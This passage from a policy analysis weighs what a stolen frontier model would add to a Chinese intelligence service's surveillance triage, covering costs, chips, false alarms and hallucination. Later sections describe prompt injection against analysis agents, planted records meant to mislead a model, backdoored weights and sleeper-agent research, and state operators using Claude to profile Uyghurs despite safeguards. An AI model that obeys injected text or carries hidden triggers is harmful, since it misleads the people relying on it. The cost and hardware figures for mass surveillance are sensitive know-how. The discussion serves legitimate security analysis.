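Published scores fit this pattern. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on science questions but by 34 or more on rewriting programs and on hacking puzzles, which involve long chains of dependent steps. Human judges rated the best Chinese system at most about two points behind in translation, and domestic models were usually ahead in extraction once trained. So the gap in agent work is many times as wide as in translation, at least in points.

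The gap is much less striking when measured in months. Mozilla put it at about four months for long tasks. Frontier models have been improving fast on such tasks, so a model a few months behind can score many points lower. The domestic model gains those points later, when it catches up.

Programming and hacking are also imperfect stand-ins for intelligence work. Both reward technical knowledge that is of little use for reading letters or listening to phone calls. They also give the model quick feedback, since a program runs or fails, while nothing in an archive shows that the model has picked the wrong person. In very long files, the model also has to remember a detail from an early page until something hundreds of pages later makes it important. The gap is probably wider in investigation than in translation, but these tests can't show how wide.

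A service could make up part of the difference with more computing. If it ran the weaker model three times on the same question, and the failures were independent, at least one run would succeed about 90% of the time. Somebody would then have to recognise which answer was right, which is fairly easy if the answer points to records that an analyst can read in ten minutes, but much harder if the model has drawn its conclusion from hundreds of small hints.

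A stolen model should have its widest lead in investigations of old records, but this work can also most easily wait for a free model to catch up, which is another point in the domestic model's favour. A stolen model could still make a real difference if an urgent question depended on the archive, such as identifying "the doctor" before the machine leaves on Thursday. The service would need to have already indexed the archive and connected the model to it.

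### What the agencies' demand suggests

American agencies want to use AI for this kind of work. In September 2026, David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected analysts to use it to evaluate disparate information much faster than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks. A few weeks earlier, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

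The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reported that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, mainly for advanced chips, though Congress still had to fund the request. A shortage of those chips was keeping the CIA and the NSA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The article described AI as particularly valuable for finding overlooked intercepts. If older models did that well enough, the agencies would have less reason to pay for hardware that can run the newest ones.

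The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the military values analysis across many records. Claude was running on classified military systems under a contract that prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. EPIC's *Government AI is coming for your data* cites a New York Times story that the government specifically wanted to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. According to Just Security, Anthropic's chief executive had warned that AI could turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

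But the Pentagon may have been fighting over who sets the rules, regardless of how good it thought the model was. Its chief technology officer said the restriction was unnecessary because law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, told Axios (*AI's mass surveillance problem*, 2026) that it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its capabilities within the law. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks, so it seems to have regarded Claude as replaceable for at least some of its work.

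The NSA's statements are also weak evidence that frontier models are better at triage. Agencies' purchases depend on what companies offer, and the NSA has published no comparison between a frontier model and a cheaper one on its own intercepts. Kosiba did not say which models the agency uses, and "access" can mean permission to test a model's security as well as to use it for work. A June directive also encouraged agencies to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one, which would be enough to explain why the NSA wants models from all of them.

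Much of the demand for the best models concerns hacking. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was talking about hacking and cyberdefence in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The NSA has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in foreign ones. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the agency lost access in June because of export controls, and that the work a US official described was a security exercise on internal networks.

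In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model to get around the chip shortage, since Mythos could run on older chips that couldn't run the newest versions of ChatGPT. The NSA's use of Mythos therefore doesn't necessarily mean that nothing else was good enough. The planned contract barred the NSA from using the model on Americans' data, which was close to the limit the Pentagon had refused to accept.

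Chinese behaviour is more relevant to the value of stealing a model, because Chinese units can choose between American models and free domestic ones. Some of them used Claude even though Anthropic bans the accounts it catches. One state security bureau used it to write an internal manual on using AI for surveillance. These units may have found Claude better than DeepSeek or Qwen, or just more convenient. Anthropic can't see units that never tried Claude, and DeepSeek often appears in the Chinese military's purchasing records.

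Operators' choices after losing access to a frontier model may be the best guide to how much they need one. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards or bans caused too much friction. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models.

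## How much of an archive can a model read, and how many false alarms would it raise?

An intelligence service can afford to have a language model read everything in a stolen archive. At late-2026 prices, reading all the OPM background forms once would cost about $1.6 million with a frontier model and $59,000 with a cheap open-weight one. With a frontier model, cost becomes a limit at a few hundred million intercepted messages a day, or at far fewer if the model reasons about each one. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost because so few of the messages matter.

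### The cost of reading everything once

AI companies charge by the token, and more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash costs $0.30 and $1.20 at peak hours and half as much at other times, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). Anthropic also halves the price of work that can wait, at least for its 5.1 models, according to its rate card. Reading with the frontier model therefore costs about 27 times as much as reading with V4.1 Flash, whether or not the job is urgent.

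People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a million hours of speech contains at most 9 billion words, or 12 billion tokens. Nobody outside the US and Chinese governments knows how long the average OPM file is. If it is 10,000 tokens, the files on 19.7 million applicants come to about 200 billion tokens. If a service intercepts a billion short messages a day, each 30 tokens long, it collects 30 billion tokens a day.

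| Material | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million hours of speech | 12 billion | $96,000 | $3,600 |
| OPM background forms | 197 billion | $1.6 million | $59,000 |
| A billion short messages (one day) | 30 billion | $240,000 | $9,000 |
| The same flow for a year | 11 trillion | $88 million | $3.3 million |

The FBI plans on each linguist getting through 1,000 hours of audio a year, so a million hours would take 1,000 linguists a year. One chip could transcribe that audio in about three weeks at the speed Alibaba reported for its small speech recogniser. A frontier model could then read the transcripts for under $100,000.

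The price difference between the two models hardly matters for a trove. Any state that could steal 22 million people's records could afford $1.6 million to read them, and it would pay that only once for each question. The difference matters more for the flow, because the state would have to pay every day.

### Where cost begins to bind

The table covers only reading. A model also needs instructions on what to look for, and it has to write an answer. Suppose the instructions are 500 tokens long and the answer is a 10-token label. The developer can store the model's intermediate results for the instructions and reuse them for every message (caching), which is much cheaper than processing the instructions again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached text, and DeepSeek charges $0.006 at peak hours. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which costs as much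 per token as the answer.

| What the model does with each of a billion messages | Claude Fable 5.2, per day | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it | $240,000 | $9,000 |
| Also reads the cached instructions and writes a label | $740,000 | $24,000 |
| Also writes 300 tokens of reasoning | $12.7 million | $384,000 |

The bottom row comes to about $4.7 billion a year for Claude and $140 million for DeepSeek. Three hundred tokens of reasoning is only a few short paragraphs, and models often write far more on hard questions.

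With $100 million a year, a service could use Claude to label about 370 million messages a day without reasoning, or 21 million with it. DeepSeek's model could label about 11 billion without reasoning, or 710 million with it. Cost would therefore limit the use of a frontier model on a large national flow, but would rarely limit the use of a cheap model.

DeepSeek's model with reasoning costs about half as much per message as Claude without reasoning. A service with a fixed number of chips might therefore have to choose between a frontier model that answers immediately and a domestic one that reasons before answering. Most published comparisons leave out this choice because they don't limit how much computing each model uses.

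Investigations also multiply the cost, because an agent rereads its notes and earlier results at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 10,000 tokens, the agent reads 2.1 million tokens, only 200,000 of them new. The reading would cost about $17 at Claude's full price, but about $2 with caching. In the privacy research described earlier, Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each account their agent investigated. At that rate, investigating every OPM applicant would cost $20 million to $79 million. A service would more likely use cheap software to choose a few thousand people and investigate only those.

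### Why prices are only a rough guide

A thief would pay for chips, electricity and engineers, but not for the developer's research or profit. The price of an open-weight model gives some idea of the difference, since anyone can download the model and sell access to it. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 31 companies selling V4.1 Flash on 8 October 2026, the cheapest at $0.018 per million tokens read. That is about a seventeenth of DeepSeek's own peak price for the same weights.

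DeepSeek has also disclosed the model's speed on Chinese hardware. One Huawei Ascend 950DT card reads about 26,000 new tokens a second in live service, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is about 2.2 billion tokens a day. At that speed, one card would read the million hours of transcripts in five or six days and the OPM forms in about 88 days. About 13 cards could keep up with a billion messages a day. Speeds on short messages may differ, because DeepSeek's users sent an average of 98,000 tokens at a time.

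Epoch AI assumes that the card costs about $20,000. Spread over four years, that is $14 a day, so the card time needed to read the OPM forms would cost about $1,200, compared with $59,000 at list price. Servers, power, staff and idle time would raise the cost, perhaps several times over, but it would probably still be well below the list price.

A stolen model might run much less efficiently than a domestic one. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips. This software manages memory, schedules the work and moves data between chips, and a Chinese service can download it for free. A thief who had only Claude's weights would have to write equivalent software to run them on the same chips. Until the thief's engineers had tuned that software, the stolen model could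 cost much more to run than the ratio of list prices suggests.

### Chips and memory

China is short of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Together, Huawei's chips would match about 880,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers usually use as a unit of computing power.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing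 power.

Triage would need only a small part of this, if the computing each model needs is proportional to its list price. Reading a billion messages a day with a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5.2 would take about 360 Ascend 950DT cards, or roughly 0.2% of Horinger's computing power. If the model also wrote labels and 300 tokens of reasoning for each message, it would need about 19,000 cards, or 12% of Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, so that share is worth about $750 million. DeepSeek's model could do the same job with about 570 cards.

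A Chinese intelligence service could surely get several hundred cards, but it might not get 19,000, because Chinese AI companies want them too. Domestic demand was already so strong in September 2026 that Huawei shelved its plans to sell the chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). That decision also hurts states friendly to China that had hoped to run a free or stolen model on Huawei's hardware.

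Renting chips abroad is a poor alternative, because an intelligence service is unlikely to put its intercepts or stolen American weights on somebody else's computers. Rentals help it only indirectly, when Chinese companies that rent abroad leave more domestic chips for other users. Chinese users' remote access to foreign data centres is equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which is more than Huawei's output for the year.

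Memory sets a minimum size for the system. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to DeepSeek (2026). It therefore needs little computation per token, but the chips still have to store every parameter. At one byte each, the parameters would nearly fill four 144-gigabyte Ascend 950DT cards. The much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least eleven of these cards, even when compressed. The size of Claude Fable 5.2 isn't public.

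Reading and writing also need different kinds of memory. A model can read many tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. When it writes, it has to keep fetching weights as it adds tokens, so memory speed limits it. Huawei makes the 950PR chip with slower memory that is easier to get in China, and reserves its scarce fast memory mainly for the 950DT. Epoch AI expects about 750,000 of the 950PR and 320,000 of the 950DT in 2026. Ordinary triage is nearly all reading, so it suits the 950PR. Long reasoning, where a frontier model would have its best chance of showing an advantage, needs the 950DT because it involves a lot of writing.

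### A hundred messages among ten million

Suppose a service collects 10 million messages, of which 100 matter. A model finds 90 of those 100 (90% recall) and mistakenly flags 1% of the irrelevant messages (a 1% false-alarm rate). That 1% is about 100,000 messages, so analysts would have to read more than 1,000 flagged messages, on average, to find each one that matters.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Relevant messages flagged | False alarms | Precision |
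|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |

If an analyst needs a minute for each flagged message, the top row means about 1,700 hours of work, or a week's work for 42 people, and the bottom row means about 18 hours. Raising recall from 90% to 99% finds nine more messages but doesn't shorten the list. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes the list short enough that analysts can read it instead of ignoring it.

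As in record linkage, a flag multiplies the starting odds, which are about 1 to 100,000 here. The multiplier is recall divided by the false-alarm rate, so it is 90 in the top row and 9,000 in the bottom row.

Raising the threshold for a flag would also cut false alarms, but it would lower recall. Suppose that the scores of relevant and irrelevant messages form two bell curves of the same width, with the relevant one centred higher. For 90% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, the centres have to be 3.6 standard deviations apart. If the service then raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, recall would drop to 46%.

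A slightly better model could recover much of that loss. If it put the centres 4.0 standard deviations apart, 11% further than before, it would find 61 of the 100 relevant messages instead of 46, with the same number of false alarms. At the looser threshold, the same improvement would raise recall only from 90% to 95%. Similarly, when Lermen and colleagues linked online accounts, longer reasoning helped a good deal at 99% precision but not at all at 90%.

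Better sorting is probably the best case for a stolen model in ordinary triage, because a small gain in telling relevant messages from irrelevant ones could help more than a large gain in fluency. A fluent translation of an irrelevant message is no use to an analyst. A service can't infer how well a model sorts messages from how fluently it writes, so it would have to run both models on the same test set and count the false alarms at the same recall.

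### Lawyers have run a similar test

Lawyers, unlike intelligence services, publish tests of how well models sort documents. In American lawsuits, a company often has to search its email and files for documents that the other side has requested. Most of the documents are irrelevant, missing a relevant one can have serious consequences, and people have to check the results. Lawyers have used trained classifiers for this work for more than a decade, and they now also use language models.

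In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to review 45,004 documents from the archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. One used aiR, a language-model tool from the software company Relativity. In the other, a 24-person team used active learning, in which software ranks the documents, people label those near the top, and the software uses their labels to rank the rest again. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the language model found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%.

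*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the two reviews had counted documents differently. In the active-learning review, a document counted as found only if a junior lawyer also accepted it, while the language model's choices counted without this check. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert judge considered relevant, so no software could have achieved much more than 64% recall with them making the final decision.

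| Method | Who made the final decision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Software | 87.7% | 28.6% |
| Active learning | Junior lawyers | 64.4% | 39.2% |
| Language model | Junior lawyers | 59.5% | not given |
| Active learning | Software | 97.2% | not given |

The 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because it seems to count all 34,409 documents that the active-learning software put forward, about three-quarters of the collection. A fairer comparison for the language model is a classifier that Cormack and Grossman trained on only 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions. It roughly matched the language model at both of aiR's settings. Converting the documents into numbers takes less than an hour, and the classifier then trains and runs in eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

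Cormack and Grossman developed this kind of classifier, so they have a reason to want it to win. The expert also judged only 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant, so the margins of error are wide, and the language model's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%. Still, if the language model had a large advantage over a classifier that costs little to run, a fair comparison should have shown it.

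The human judges were inconsistent too. Of all the documents that either the expert or the junior lawyers called relevant, they agreed on only 32%. The expert and the language model agreed on 42% at the model's stricter setting and 28% at its looser one. In older studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, even an expert who judged the same documents twice agreed with himself on only 60% to 81%. Analysts probably disagree about intercepts as well, so a service that tests two models against one analyst's judgments may partly measure which model happens to match that analyst's preferences.

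The false-alarm rate is the most worrying result for an intelligence service. The language model wrongly flagged about 160 of the 927 irrelevant documents in the expert's sample, or 17%. At that rate, it would raise 1.7 million false alarms on 10 million irrelevant messages. Most intercepted messages would be easier to rule out, because they are about things like dinner or football, while an opioid maker's files contain many nearly relevant documents. But no public test shows whether the model could reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

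Many years before language models could do this work, older systems achieved lower false-alarm rates on rarer material. Cormack and Grossman cite a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, where 0.3% to 1.5% were relevant to each request. Precision ranged from 67%, with 87% recall, to 88%, with 69% recall. Those results imply false-alarm rates below 1%.

The classifier needs relevant examples to learn from, and these can be rare. In the opioid archive, 7.3% of the documents were relevant, so a random 2,000 would include about 146. In the example of 10 million messages, a random 2,000 would almost certainly include none. A language model can start from a written description instead. Relativity's *aiR for Review* describes a tool that judges each document separately against written criteria and does not learn from earlier ones. Such a tool would help a service that had just learned of a new smuggling route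 and had no old messages about it. The language model could find the first few dozen examples, analysts could check them, and a cheap classifier could then learn from those.

This evidence suggests that a service with thousands of past decisions by its own analysts already has the data to build a good filter, and would lose little if its language model were a few months old. None of the evidence compares a frontier model with an open-weight one.

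### Where in a cascade a stolen model would sit

In a cascade, cheap models discard most of the material and expensive ones read what remains. GCHQ's rules for discarding traffic before a search work on the same principle. Chinese military engineers have considered it for language models too. In September 2024, as Haver describes, the Systems Engineering Institute of the Academy of Military Sciences applied for a patent on a system that combines large and lightweight models to summarise public information. According to the application, the system would produce high-quality summaries at low cost.

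DeepSeek's model could label all 10 million messages for about $240. With 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would pass on 90 relevant messages and about 100,000 false alarms. Claude could then reason about each of those for about $1,300 in total, compared with $127,000 for reasoning about all 10 million. It would cost about $8,000 more to give Claude 10,000 tokens of earlier messages for each one, so that it might work out who "the doctor" was.

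At a billion messages a day, the same two-stage system would cost about $55 million a year before any added context. Having Claude reason about every message would cost $4.7 billion. The two-stage system therefore removes most of the domestic model's cost advantage, and a service with a modest number of chips could afford to run a stolen model.

The stolen model would belong at the end of the chain, just before the analyst, where it would mostly remove false alarms. Suppose it dismissed 99% of the 100,000 false alarms and kept 86 of the 90 relevant messages, while a domestic model in the same place dismissed 98% and kept 85. The stolen model would then keep one more relevant message and save analysts from reading about 1,000 irrelevant ones, or 17 hours of work at a minute each. These figures are invented, and the real gain could be smaller, because the false alarms that get through the first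 model are the hardest to recognise, such as a novelist describing a bomb, and the second model may make the same mistakes.

The stolen model could not recover the ten relevant messages that the first model had discarded. To recover them, the service would have to either loosen the first model's threshold, which would leave more messages to read later, or train that model on better examples. A stolen model could help label those examples, but so could a free one.

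The service could also have Claude reread all 9.9 million discarded messages, without reasoning, for about $7,300. If Claude's false-alarm rate were 0.01%, analysts would have about 1,000 more messages to read in search of the missing ten. This would let the service estimate its own recall, which it can rarely do. DeepSeek's model could do the same check with reasoning for about $3,800, but it would be more likely to repeat its earlier mistakes.

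## Can the service trust what the model reports?

An intelligence service would have to check either model's reports. The best American models give more consistent answers than cheap Chinese ones, but a service can make up much of the difference by asking the cheap model several times. The adversary that built a stolen model might have altered the copy, while a domestic model is more likely to distort political material. A good forgery could fool both. The choice of model matters much less if analysts approve whatever it produces.

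### Invented and inconsistent answers

Language models sometimes add details that aren't in the source. In the call from the port city, the man said that Sami had the papers and that the machine would leave on Thursday. A model might summarise this as "Sami will leave with the machine on Thursday." That sounds plausible, but nobody on the call said that Sami would leave.

Vectara, a software company, measures how often models add unsupported information when summarising articles from a private collection. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 10.4% of its summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10.6%, as of March 2026. Vectara designed the test to be hard for the best models, so the rates on short phone calls may be lower.

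HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* compared American and Chinese models from 2025. It ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude series above the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, and found DeepSeek's models relatively weak. But it found that models mostly kept to the text they were given and made more errors about outside facts. Triage depends mainly on keeping to the text, so the American lead may matter less for triage.

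The choice among free models can greatly affect how often the service gets invented answers. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, many of them Chinese, for Kamiwaza, a company that sells AI to businesses. Roig generated documents from a database of made-up facts, then asked about people and things that appeared nowhere in them, so any specific answer had to be invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best result was 1.2% invented answers, and other top models were at 5% to 7%. On the same Nvidia chips and settings, Zhipu's GLM 4.5 invented 1.6% of its answers and DeepSeek V3 invented 29%. Roig tested no closed models. A frontier model might do better than GLM 4.5 on this test, but by at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with the gap of about 27 points between GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.

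Every model Roig tested did worse with longer inputs, and at 200,000 tokens each invented more than 10% of its answers. A service should therefore see fewer invented answers when it feeds a model one message at a time than when it loads a whole case file, as it would for an investigation.

Roig found that DeepSeek V3.1 invented 6% to 8% of its answers on Nvidia servers and 14% on AMD servers, although the weights were the same. The type of chip made little difference for most other models, so Roig suspected that the two sets of servers ran different versions of the software that operates the model. A thief who had to write new software to run stolen weights on Huawei's chips could introduce a similar fault without noticing it.

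A model can also answer the same question differently each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a system that reads only text should be more consistent. The main comparison covers models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show how Chinese models would do.

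*EarthRecord* (2026) does include Chinese models. Each model answered 226 questions based on satellite images three times. The counts give these shares:

| Model | Right on an average try | Right all three times | Right at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 77% | 81% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 68% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69% | 54% | 71% |
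| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% | 67% |

DeepSeek's model was right as often as GPT-6 Astra on an average try, but it was much less likely to be right all three times. This inconsistency is easier to fix than missing knowledge. If a service asked DeepSeek's model three times and took the majority answer, it would be right on at least 84% of the questions, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. At the list prices given earlier, reading everything three times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would still cost about a ninth as much as reading it once with Claude Fable 5.2.

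Voting works for labels such as "relevant", but it's hard to take a majority of three differently worded summaries. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Messages are very different from satellite images, so a service would have to repeat the test on its own material.

### Source links and human checks

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets out how American intelligence analysts should reason and report. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by a US Air Force intelligence unit, lists three of the directive's requirements: analysis should be objective, independent of political considerations and traceable to its sources. The unit pointed out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs and can make up its sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst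 who did the same. A Chinese service doesn't have to follow ICD 203, but it needs traceable reports for the same reasons.

The usual remedy is to link every statement to a record. The service's software finds passages relevant to the question, and the model writes a report from them, attaching a record number and a short quotation to each sentence. An ordinary program can then confirm that the record exists and contains those words. This check needs almost no computing power, works with either model, and catches invented sources, including the kind of invented finding that Claude gave the hackers who used it in 2025.

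A link doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence. The model could write "Sami will leave with the machine on Thursday" and link to the correct call even if nobody on the call said that, and only someone who opened the transcript would see the mistake. A second model could check the sentence against the passage first, but it may misread the passage in the same way. Links also don't show what the model left out.

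If a report contains 30 linked statements and an analyst needs a minute to check each one, a hundred such reports a day would take 50 hours to check, or a full day's work for about six people. If a stolen model halved the share of wrong statements from 10% to 5%, the analysts would still have to check all 30 in each report, because they wouldn't know which were wrong. A lower error rate saves them time only if it is low enough for the service to check a sample instead. Checking a sample may be acceptable for most triage, where a wrong summary wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but it isn't when the report names somebody as a foreign agent.

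Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences reached similar conclusions in 2023. According to Haver, they recommended that intelligence staff work alongside the models and that developers find ways to trace what a model writes and verify its reliability.

### False records and text meant for the model

A model can report a document accurately and still mislead the service if the document is false. For example, if someone plants an email falsely saying that Dan met Irina Petrova in Lisbon, a model that extracts its contents perfectly will still record the meeting.

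The Chinese military has worried about this since before ChatGPT. Its official newspaper warned in 2020 that rival agencies could use deepfakes, convincing fake video or audio, to interfere with intelligence work. The Academy of Military Sciences researchers wrote in 2023 that competitors could use generative AI to produce fake technical documents. In 2024, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argued that deepfakes made public sources much harder to use. Haver notes that Chinese counterintelligence could use the same methods against Western analysts.

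Most of these warnings concern material from the internet, where anyone can publish. It's harder to plant false records in a database that is later stolen, but a government that expects a theft could do it. People who suspect their phones are tapped can also lie during calls.

The best defence is to compare records that no single forger controls. An invented official may have a convincing personnel file but no insurance record, hotel bookings or flights. A database program can find many such gaps without a language model. Judging whether a gap is suspicious takes more skill, and a frontier model may be better at it.

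The same skill could also mislead a frontier model. Someone who knew that the service combined clues, as in the search for the dentist, could plant three harmless-looking records that together pointed to the wrong man. A small model that scored each record separately would dismiss all three, but a frontier model would connect them. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, so it's only a plausible weakness.

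Text can also target the model directly, for example by telling any machine that reads a message to treat it as unimportant. Developers call this prompt injection, and training models to resist it has only partly worked. The damage depends partly on how the service uses the model. If each copy reads one message and can only return a label, a successful trick hides only that message. An agent that carries its notes from record to record could take a false instruction from one document and apply it to the rest of the investigation.

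A stolen frontier model may resist such tricks better than a domestic one, because its developer has had to protect customers whose agents read untrusted web pages and email. But American agencies could practise on the developer's own copy until they found wording that worked. Anyone can download an open-weight model and do the same. If the service trained a domestic model further on its own intercepts, outsiders would have no copy to practise on, though tricks that work on the original model might still work on it.

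### A model built by an adversary

American developers train their models to refuse some requests, and a stolen copy would keep that training. Refusals are probably a minor obstacle, though. Operators linked to the Chinese state got Claude to profile Uyghurs and sort stolen data while it was running on Anthropic's computers, with the company's other safeguards in place. The service could also retrain a stolen model to refuse less, but it would then have to check that the retraining hadn't damaged anything else. Silent omissions would be a bigger problem than refusals, because an analyst notices a refusal.

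The more serious worry is that someone altered the weights before the theft. A developer that expected spies could leave a doctored copy where they would find it. Such a model might work normally on every test and fail only on particular subjects.

Research suggests that a stolen model could have hidden behaviour, and that this would be hard to rule out. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described models trained to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which lasted longest in the largest models. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden goal. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal, and the fourth, which had neither, did not. A thief would have the weights but perhaps not the training data, so its access would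 fall between theirs. Unlike a thief, the teams also knew that there was something to find.

There is no public evidence that any developer has planted a doctored copy. A company would be unlikely to put a hidden fault in the weights it uses to serve customers, so it would have to keep a separate doctored copy and hope that the thief took that one. But the American government already encourages a milder form of sabotage when it advises companies to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The service would have to take the risk of a doctored copy seriously, and the suspicion alone would make the stolen model less valuable. A cautious service would not use the model for decisions where a planted error could do the most harm, such as whether one of its own sources is a double agent, even though it might most want a better model for those decisions.

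Open-weight models could contain hidden behaviour too. A state that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has to consider what Beijing might have wanted in it. But many people use and examine a public model and can publish what they find, while a thief has to examine a secret copy alone. A Chinese service using a Chinese model can also ask the developer how it was trained.

### Party doctrine and Western values

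The domestic model's main weakness is political bias. Haver warns that Chinese military intelligence could lose objectivity if its analysts use models built to conform to Communist Party ideology or trained on biased analysis. Such a model would fall short of ICD 203's standards for objectivity and independence from politics.

Chinese police researchers have the opposite worry, and by their standard a stolen American model would be the biased one. In a 2024 article that Haver describes, researchers at the People's Public Security University of China warned that ChatGPT might carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the Party's ideological leadership of it. They listed "ideological neutrality" among the harmful influences.

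Ideology should make little difference to most triage. A model's political bias doesn't affect how it transcribes a phone number or matches a hotel record to a personnel file. Bias could matter when the service asks for a judgement about people's opinions. A model trained to Party doctrine might label an ordinary complaint from a Uyghur shopkeeper as separatism, which would increase false alarms. It might also understate how much Taiwanese voters dislike Beijing's policies. Neither Haver nor the police researchers measured how often such errors happen.

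A stolen model might give a more accurate account in such cases, but the service doesn't need to steal one to get a second opinion. It could download an American open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma 4, and compare its answers with the domestic model's. Analysts might not pass on the less welcome answer, though, because those who work under the same doctrine may already be softening their reports themselves.

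### Twenty seconds a name

Israel's use of Lavender, a scoring system rather than a language model, is the best-known case of people relying too much on a machine's output. According to *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It learned the traits of known militants and looked for them in everyone else. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) suggests that these traits could include sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones.

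About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then approved its general use. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer, who called himself a stamp of approval, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an airstrike, checking only that it was a man.

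If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people didn't belong to an armed group. Lavender had scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so the false-alarm rate would be under 0.2%. That is very good for message triage but terrible for choosing whom to bomb.

The true error rate may well have been higher. According to Abraham, officers lowered the score needed for a target when they ran short of targets, because their commanders kept demanding more. The system then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The sample couldn't measure errors at a threshold the army adopted later. The officer who described the 20-second check said most mistakes came from phones that militants had passed to a son, a brother or someone else, and checking the target's sex would not catch those.

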